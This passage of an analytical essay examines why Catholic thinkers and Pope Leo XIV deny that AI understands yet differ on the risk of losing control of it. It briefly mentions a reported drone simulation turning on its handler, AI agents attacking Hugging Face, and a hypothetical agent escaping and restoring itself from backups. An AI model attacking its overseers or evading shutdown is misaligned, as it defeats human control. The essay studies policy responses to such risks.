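Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, agrees with Costa that no machine has real intelligence, but he is far more worried. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he treats wisdom, moral reasoning and the orientation towards truth as qualities of the soul that no algorithm can have, however well it imitates them. He uses the biblical phrase "breath of life" but not Aquinas's arguments, so his denial is Christian without being specifically Thomist. He calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate too many critical decisions to them. He opposes developing superintelligence without broad, verified scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and without clear public consent.

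The denial that AI understands supports part of this position. If a machine has no wisdom, people who let it rule them are submitting to what Benanti calls a "lifeless authority". But the denial doesn't explain why a machine might be uncontrollable, and Benanti doesn't describe how it could become so.

A commenter on the essay worried that talk of a divine spark could lead people to assume that AI will never be creative enough to be dangerous. Even if we have souls and machines don't, the commenter wrote, we don't know exactly what souls *do*, so we can't infer from their absence that AI's achievements will be limited. This is a good reply to Briggs, but it doesn't refute Benanti, who doesn't assume such limits and wants evidence of control before anyone builds a superintelligence.

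Developers could object that scientists may never agree, which would turn Benanti's condition into a permanent ban, and we would lose any cures a superintelligence might have found. He could answer that the condition still allows researchers to build less powerful medical systems. But it would also have allowed OpenAI to run its July tests, since those agents were not superintelligent. His wider objection to uncontrollable systems covers those agents, but a company can act on it only if it knows which of its systems are uncontrollable.

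Michael Hanby, a Catholic philosopher at the John Paul II Institute in Washington, attacks the idea that AI is a neutral tool. In Catholic World Report's *The Artificial God* (2025), he calls this idea the "Boromir paradigm", after the warrior in *The Lord of the Rings* who wants good people to use the enemy's ring for good purposes. Hanby also denies that AI has an intellect. He quotes Aquinas's explanation that *intelligere*, the Latin for "to understand", means to read what is inside a thing.

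Hanby thinks this lack makes AI more of a threat. If we use AI to remember things and finish our thoughts, we may lose the ability to do so ourselves, as drivers who rely on GPS lose their sense of direction. AI doesn't have to be brilliant for this to happen, and he suggests that its mediocrity "might well make it more dangerous". Feser also fears machines that are dumber than we are, but he is worried about wrong answers, while Hanby's worry about lost abilities would remain even if the answers were right.

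Hanby says the threat doesn't ultimately depend on what AI can and can't do. This is plausible for a gradual surrender, but a sudden escape does depend on whether a system can copy itself, hide and overcome resistance. He says nobody can predict the future with certainty, and he proposes no laws or tests against either danger. In his defence, a society that has stopped thinking for itself is unlikely to write good laws about AI. He ends with a psalm about idols that have mouths but do not speak.

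The philosopher Andy Mullins comes closest to addressing whether a Thomist can deny that AI understands and still fear it. He teaches at the University of Notre Dame Australia, a Catholic university, but doesn't state his own faith. In *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, Mullins (2025) argues from Aquinas that people are rational because they share in God's being. This rationality comes from God and not from matter, so no machine could develop it, however complex. Mullins then argues that a machine doesn't need rationality to make war on us. He is responding to people such as Wang, who holds that machines without self-awareness or emotions can't be a threat because they have no inner drive to dominate.

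Mullins imagines a planet of snakes that cannot reason but have acquired the best tricks of every other animal. They post lookouts, force lizards and insects to build their mounds, and recognise particular humans. Some chase people into dead-end canyons where others are waiting, and the snakes eventually kill every human on the planet. They needed only animal appetites to do this, and Mullins suggests that sensors and conditioning could make a machine's responses mimic those appetites, with no conscience to restrain them.

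The story goes further than Aquinas's wolf, because the snakes defeat people who are organised and know they are in danger. But Mullins chose the ending, so the story shows only that such a defeat is conceivable. For evidence about real machines, he cites a 2023 report of a US Air Force simulation in which a drone turned on its handler. He admits that others have since played the report down. The officer who described the simulation later said that nobody had run it. But Mullins mainly wants to remove a philosophical reason for thinking the danger impossible, and a conceivable case is enough for that.

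Mullins's remedy is less convincing. He thinks that educating developers and policymakers in justice, the habit of respecting other people, is a better protection than safeguards in the software. But just engineers can still train a dangerous system without realising it. Mullins could reply that just engineers would pay for tests and stop if the results were alarming. They probably would, but then they would be relying on the tests as well as their own good character.

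### Where the writers stand

Green, Jones, DiIulio and the National Catholic Reporter's columnist don't say whether AI understands, so they don't belong in a table that sorts writers by their answer. Augros answers that question, but we can't infer from his view about where goals come from whether he thinks people could lose control of AI. Larrey's place in the table is debatable because of what he said in 2023.

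All the writers in the table deny that AI understands, yet they disagree about loss of control, so the denial can't by itself explain the disagreement. The denial might still make the whole group less worried than they would otherwise be. To test that, we would need to compare them with Catholics who think AI does understand, and the table includes none.

| | Stresses loss of control | Discounts loss of control |
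| --- | --- | --- |
| Denies that AI understands | Benanti; Hanby (gradual loss); Mullins (faith not stated) | Feser; Costa; Larrey (from 2024); Briggs (faith not stated) |
| Affirms that AI understands | None | None |

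## Philosophy or institution as the source of Catholic priorities

Benanti, Feser and Costa all deny that AI understands anything, but only Benanti treats losing control of it as an urgent danger, so something other than the denial must explain the difference. For the Vatican, the obvious candidates are institutional: what its offices exist to do, which outsiders they talk to, and world events when they write.

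Häggström's conjecture about Pope Leo is a philosophical explanation, in which Catholics neglect loss of control because they think AI has no real intelligence. The institutional explanation is that their traditions and jobs direct them to other subjects, so they would neglect loss of control whatever they thought about intelligence. If so, their silence about the risk doesn't show that they deny it.

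### What each explanation predicts

| | If the denial sets priorities | If institutions set priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over time | Attention to loss of control stays low while the denial stands | Attention rises and falls with mandates, partners and events |
| Across people | The firmest deniers worry least | People with similar work and contacts worry about similar things |
| Across offices | Offices that share the denial neglect the danger equally | Each office raises the danger where it touches its usual work |

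The institutional explanation is too easy to support, because anyone can find a meeting or a news story that came shortly before a papal speech, so it is credible only if it rules something out. It would be weakened if a Vatican office responsible for AI safety, in regular contact with worried researchers, still ignored loss of control after a serious incident. The philosophical explanation would be weakened if someone became much more worried about loss of control without changing his mind about what AI understands.

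Both explanations could be partly right. The denial might make all Catholics somewhat less worried than they would otherwise be, while events make them more worried in some years than in others.

### Work, the poor and the bomb

Leo XIV connected AI with labour from the start. Duffy and Lamb (2025) explain in *Pope Leo calls for an ethical AI framework* that he took his name from Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights to a fair wage and to form unions. According to Quartz's *The Pope has a message for AI executives*, Leo XIV said in his first public address as pope that AI brought "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor." Someone trained in this tradition will ask who loses a job to a new machine, who profits and who can't afford to use it. These are good questions, but they don't lead to asking whether anyone can switch the machine off.

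At a Vatican forum in October 2024, McLellan reports in *AI ethics at the Vatican*, Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked the Church to call for a pause on AGI until someone works out how to control it. Anthony Granado, an official of the US bishops' conference, spoke instead about people who lose their jobs and have nothing to fall back on. He said the bishops were looking for ways to limit the losses. The conference already worked on employment, which is enough to explain his choice of subject, whatever he thinks about machine understanding.

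Cardinal Michael Czerny, who helped present *Magnifica Humanitas*, told CBS News that it "is not about AI" but about the human condition in the time of AI, according to MEAWW's *Pope Leo XIV warns AI could make humanity 'less human'*. That partly answers the critics who expected a survey of AI risks. But an AI system that nobody could stop would greatly change the human condition, so his answer doesn't fully excuse omitting that risk.

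The Church's other long-standing concern is disarmament. When Leo explained in May why he wanted to "disarm" AI, he recalled the Church's work against nuclear weapons. According to the text the Vatican published, he argued that every great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". Benanti makes the same comparison in Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026), but says it fails in one respect, because governments keep nuclear weapons in facilities where inspectors can count them, whereas AI "is not this visible".

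If disarmament shaped the Vatican's thinking, we would expect its officials to treat extinction through AI as a question about weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* does this by discussing existential risk in its section on war. The denial that AI understands does not explain that placement. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail fits the same pattern. It opens with the Vatican's early warnings of an AI apocalypse, but its examples are mostly false information that starts a war and weapons that nobody can govern.

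### Drafters and contested forecasts

The people who write a text also influence what it leaves out, and the Vatican departments behind *Antiqua et Nova* deal with doctrine, culture and education. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, reports that at the encyclical's launch Cardinal Fernández, who heads the doctrinal department, discussed its "most theological" passages and Anna Rowlands discussed social doctrine. Neither specialises in how software escapes control. But the speakers at a launch may not have drafted the text, so the line-up is only weak evidence about who chose the encyclical's subjects.

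Häggström thinks, based on reports by two other writers, that an AI model very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. If he is right, the wording of paragraph 99 is weaker evidence of Leo's private reasoning than Häggström takes it to be. But Leo approved and signed the encyclical, so the denial is still his.

Another possible cause is reluctance to endorse forecasts that might prove wrong. According to Levin in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, Leo's warning in paragraph 98 that statements about AI soon go out of date seems to have kept him from discussing dangers that depend on technical capabilities, such as new viruses designed with AI. Before the encyclical came out, Jones had similarly predicted in Compact that the Vatican would not want to speak too soon about superintelligence and then have later developments contradict it.

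Leo gives some support to this reading. He says in the encyclical that on many concrete questions the Church doesn't claim to offer a final opinion, and encourages honest debate among experts (quoted in 24 Chasa, *Папа Лъв XIV призова за диалог между науката и етиката*). He also says that he isn't attempting a comprehensive treatment of AI, because "authoritative contributions already exist", including some from within the Church (*A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, which reprints that part of the encyclical). If he had *Antiqua et Nova* in mind, he may have left out existential risk partly because the Vatican had already covered it.

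A critic could object that Leo's caution is selective, since he confidently denies that AI understands even though many philosophers and engineers disagree. Leo could answer that the Church claims to know what a human being is, but not what software will do in five years. That distinction is reasonable, but people can warn of a danger without forecasting it, as a ferry company does when it shows passengers where the lifeboats are. So caution better explains why Leo gave no date or probability for a catastrophe than why he didn't mention one.

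### Contacts with companies

Ahmed reports in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI* that the Church has been talking to technology firms for nearly a decade through meetings called the Minerva Dialogues. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in 2020, and in June 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic sent representatives to a conference in Rome that ended inside the Vatican. Aleteia adds that people from Meta, Google and Amazon visited Leo before he published the encyclical, and that Anthropic was holding briefings for religious leaders at its San Francisco offices.

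It is hard to say which way such contacts would push the Vatican. A company that sells software to hospitals would probably rather discuss fairness than a ban on its next model. The heads of two AI companies reassured Larrey about their safeguards. But some people in the industry warn of catastrophe. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke beside Leo at the launch and called some behaviour inside AI models "mysterious, even unsettling". He also asked for informed critics who would tell the companies when they were failing.

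Contact with companies therefore predicts little unless we know which company and what its staff said. It also can't be enough to make the Vatican worry about loss of control. Leo had met people from the industry before May and still published an encyclical that, on Levin's reading, never mentions catastrophic risk.

### A commission with a modest task

Leo approved a commission on AI on 3 May, and *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) sets out its composition and task. Seven bodies each send a representative: the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, and the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. The department for human development coordinates the commission for the first year and helps the members share information about their AI projects, including rules for using AI inside the Holy See.

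Much of this was internal administration. According to Angelus News, Leo told reporters in September that the commission had begun partly as a way to coordinate the use of AI within Vatican City. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* describes a wider task, saying that the commission will also help monitor the dangers mentioned in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Read strictly, that wording doesn't require the commission's members to watch for dangers that the encyclical leaves out.

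The commission's contacts soon extended beyond its written task. Leo said that people in many fields had approached the Vatican since the encyclical. On 30 October the commission's members met Tegmark, Stuart Russell and other researchers. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that the meeting was most divided over whether AI might surpass human abilities and escape its makers' control. Czerny told the meeting he wanted to know "who should do what". The commission had not produced a policy on loss of control, but its members had heard the case for one from people who had argued it for years.

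### The test over time

Vatican statements about what AI lacks hardly changed between January 2025 and October 2026. *Antiqua et Nova* denied that AI can think. In June 2025 Leo said that access to data "must not be confused with intelligence". In May 2026 he denied that AI understands what it produces, and on 8 October, according to Aleteia, he told an academic audience that "algorithms compile data; they do not cultivate wisdom".

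Over the same period, attention to loss of control fell and then rose. The Vatican named existential risk in January 2025, Leo left it out of the encyclical, and between August and October 2026 he spoke three times about controlling or surviving AI. The denial of AI understanding stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain either change. It may still have kept attention lower throughout than it would have been otherwise.

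The Vatican's denial of AI understanding was more sweeping in 2025 than in the encyclical, yet the 2025 text gave more attention to human extinction. That text extended the denial to future AGI, which it said would remain merely functional, while Levin notes that Leo avoided ruling on whether future models might have experiences or suffer. This makes it harder to defend the philosophical explanation by arguing that the denial became firmer in the encyclical. Two texts can't establish a trend, but they count against the rule that firmer denial brings less concern.

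Several things changed between May and October. The new commission met for the first time in June, according to the website of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. By late September, several AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", as The New Indian Express reports.

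There is little evidence that the July attack led Leo to raise the question of control. Almost seven weeks after the attack began, he told an institute for public administration that the speed of innovation made him ask whether people would be able to control these machines (Holy See Press Office, 2026). He added that humanity might become "the victim of its own inventions", in MercoPress's (2026) translation. He gave speed as his reason, and he had already remarked on AI's speed in the encyclical.

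Leo had also shown some concern about control before the attack. On 8 July, three days before the main break-in began, Cardinal Parolin sent a message on Leo's behalf to a UN summit on AI. Parolin wrote that accounts of misuse and of "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had helped prompt the encyclical (Leo XIV (2026), in *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*). A footnote traces these accounts to Leo's speech in May, which was about weapons and about algorithms that deny people healthcare or jobs. An agent that escapes from a laboratory is a different problem, but someone already troubled by ungovernable weapons could easily come to worry about it too.

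Some of the apparent rise may come from the occasions on which Leo spoke. In September he was answering a reporter's question about catastrophic risks, and in October he was addressing people who study them. A pope who meets more safety researchers will talk more about safety, even if his own priorities stay the same. This is still institutional influence on what he says, but it may not affect what he would choose to write about.

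His older concerns remained alongside the new one. On 21 August, a week before he asked whether people could control AI, he told Catholic legislators that AI could become a vehicle for "economic colonialism" (Fortune (2026)). We would expect this if the tradition that began with *Rerum Novarum* still set most of the agenda and events added to it.

A fairer test is possible from 2027, because another member of the commission can take over its coordination after the first year. If the Pontifical Academy of Sciences takes over and Vatican texts begin to discuss testing and shutdown while still denying that AI understands, that would support the view that institutional mandates set the priorities better than any explanation devised afterwards. If the same subjects dominate whoever is in charge, that view will look weaker.

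### The test across people

The Catholics who most firmly deny that AI understands are not the least worried about loss of control. Benanti denies it as firmly as Costa does, and the two differ more in their contacts than in their philosophy. Benanti advises the Vatican, attended a summit on AI hosted by King Charles, and chaired the morning session with Russell and Tegmark in October. He regularly hears from people who take loss of control seriously. However, his concern may have led to those contacts, since worried people are more likely to accept such invitations.

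The philosophical explanation fits non-religious authors even less well. Bender and Gebru deny that language models understand and set existential risk aside. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who took part in the October meeting, has argued for years that language models lack a real understanding of the world, but he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Much of his concern is about unreliable and misused AI, so he is a clearer example of someone who denies understanding and warns about AI than of someone who expects a takeover.

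Valérie Pisano, who runs the Canadian research institute Mila, told the same meeting that AI can't be alive and never will be. She also asked for systems that are safer by design, and for laws and treaties. Her claim is about life rather than understanding, but she too is certain that machines will always lack something important about human minds, and she still wants protection from them.

These examples show that the denial doesn't determine what someone fears, but it may still have some influence, since a handful of prominent people may be unusual. Levin raises the possibility that Leo could be worried himself and still reassure his readers by accident, which no study of popes and professors could rule out. He thinks Leo's denial is correct in the theological sense Leo probably intends, but most people use "understand" more loosely. A parish priest who reads that AI doesn't understand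 may conclude that it can't do dangerous things that would take a human a great deal of understanding.

A survey could test this by asking Catholics and non-Catholics whether AI understands what it produces and whether it might escape human control, then comparing people with similar education and exposure to news about AI. An experiment would be better. Researchers could give paragraph 99 to a randomly chosen half of a group of Catholics and an unrelated text to the other half, then ask everyone how dangerous AI is. Jones writes in Compact that a majority wants AI regulation and safety testing, but he gives no figures for Catholics, and people can want regulation without fearing loss of control.

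### Outside influence in both directions

The Future of Life Institute helped bring about some of the Catholic attention that might otherwise seem to come from Catholic thought. Tegmark appealed to the Church in 2024. Before the encyclical came out, Jones, who works for the institute, urged Leo to address superintelligence. The institute organised the October meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life, and the day ended with a short film the institute had helped produce about the race to build AI.

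This makes the recent statements weaker evidence about where Catholic philosophy leads on its own. If contact with companies can shift the Vatican's attention away from loss of control, so can contact with campaigners shift it back. Someone who discounts the Rome Call because Microsoft signed it should also ask who invited the audience on 30 October.

The institute's involvement doesn't show that it was the source of Leo's concern about control. Archbishop Tomasi was warning about loss of control over armed robots nine years before Tegmark's appeal, and Leo had asked his question about control two months before the October meeting. The Church also has influence to offer in return. Tegmark told the meeting that the Vatican's "firm moral leadership" could help steer AI development, and Olah wanted moral critics whom money couldn't sway. Campaigners and companies go to Rome partly because they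 think a pope can influence people they can't. Aleteia reports criticism of the Vatican's links with Anthropic on these grounds, as the company sells the kind of system Leo was warning about.

### Concern and remedy

Denying that AI understands may influence what Catholics propose to do about AI more than how much they worry about it. The best evidence is Leo XIV's speech on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He quotes the statement in paragraph 99 that AI has no body, experiences neither joy nor pain, and doesn't know from within what responsibility means, then immediately argues against giving AI systems rights or legal personality.

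The reasoning seems to be that only someone who can understand what he has done can answer for it. If no machine can understand what it does, a person must answer for everything it does, and the law must make it possible to identify that person. Leo ends the speech by calling for institutions that can put ethical principles into practice, which he calls perhaps the most urgent challenge. In the translation in AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*, he wants "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for harm. At the same meeting, Benanti asked for binding rules, institutions able to check compliance, and a person who answers for every decision that involves a machine.

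Someone who thought that AI understood might put more hope in the machine and try to give it a conscience, reason with it, or eventually hold it responsible. In paragraph 107, Leo is wary of relying on a "more moral AI," partly because a few companies would choose its morals. That concern about power would apply even if the AI understood perfectly. Denying that AI understands adds the point that a machine can't take over the responsibility of the people who built it.

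This account explains why Leo could become more worried without revising paragraph 99. In June 2025 he used the word "tool" to direct attention to users, saying that tools draw much of their ethical force "from the intentions of the individuals that wield them" (Holy See Press Office (2025)). In October 2026 he used it to keep companies from shifting responsibility onto their machines, in a speech where he also preferred reliable systems to powerful ones that nobody can control. His concern was broader in the second speech, but it rested on the same belief about machines.

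The account fits other Catholics less well. Feser advises people to trust computers less, Mullins wants to educate developers in justice, and Hanby proposes no laws. These remedies are all about people. The step from people to treaties and oversight probably comes from the Church's social teaching and diplomatic experience, so the denial of AI understanding and the institutions may each explain part of the remedy. Russell and Pisano also want regulation, and neither needs Aquinas's philosophy to justify it.

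Holding people responsible for what an AI does has a weakness as a remedy for loss of control. If the law makes a named director answer for everything his company's AI agent does, he will probably pay for more tests before releasing it, which makes an escape less likely. But if the agent escapes anyway and keeps restoring itself from backups, sending the director to prison won't stop it. Independent oversight helps only if the inspectors know what to look for and can block a release, which takes engineering as well as law. Leo allows for the engineering when he calls for more scientific research into AI's inner workings in paragraph 98, but on 30 October he spent far more time on who must answer for a machine than on how to stop one.
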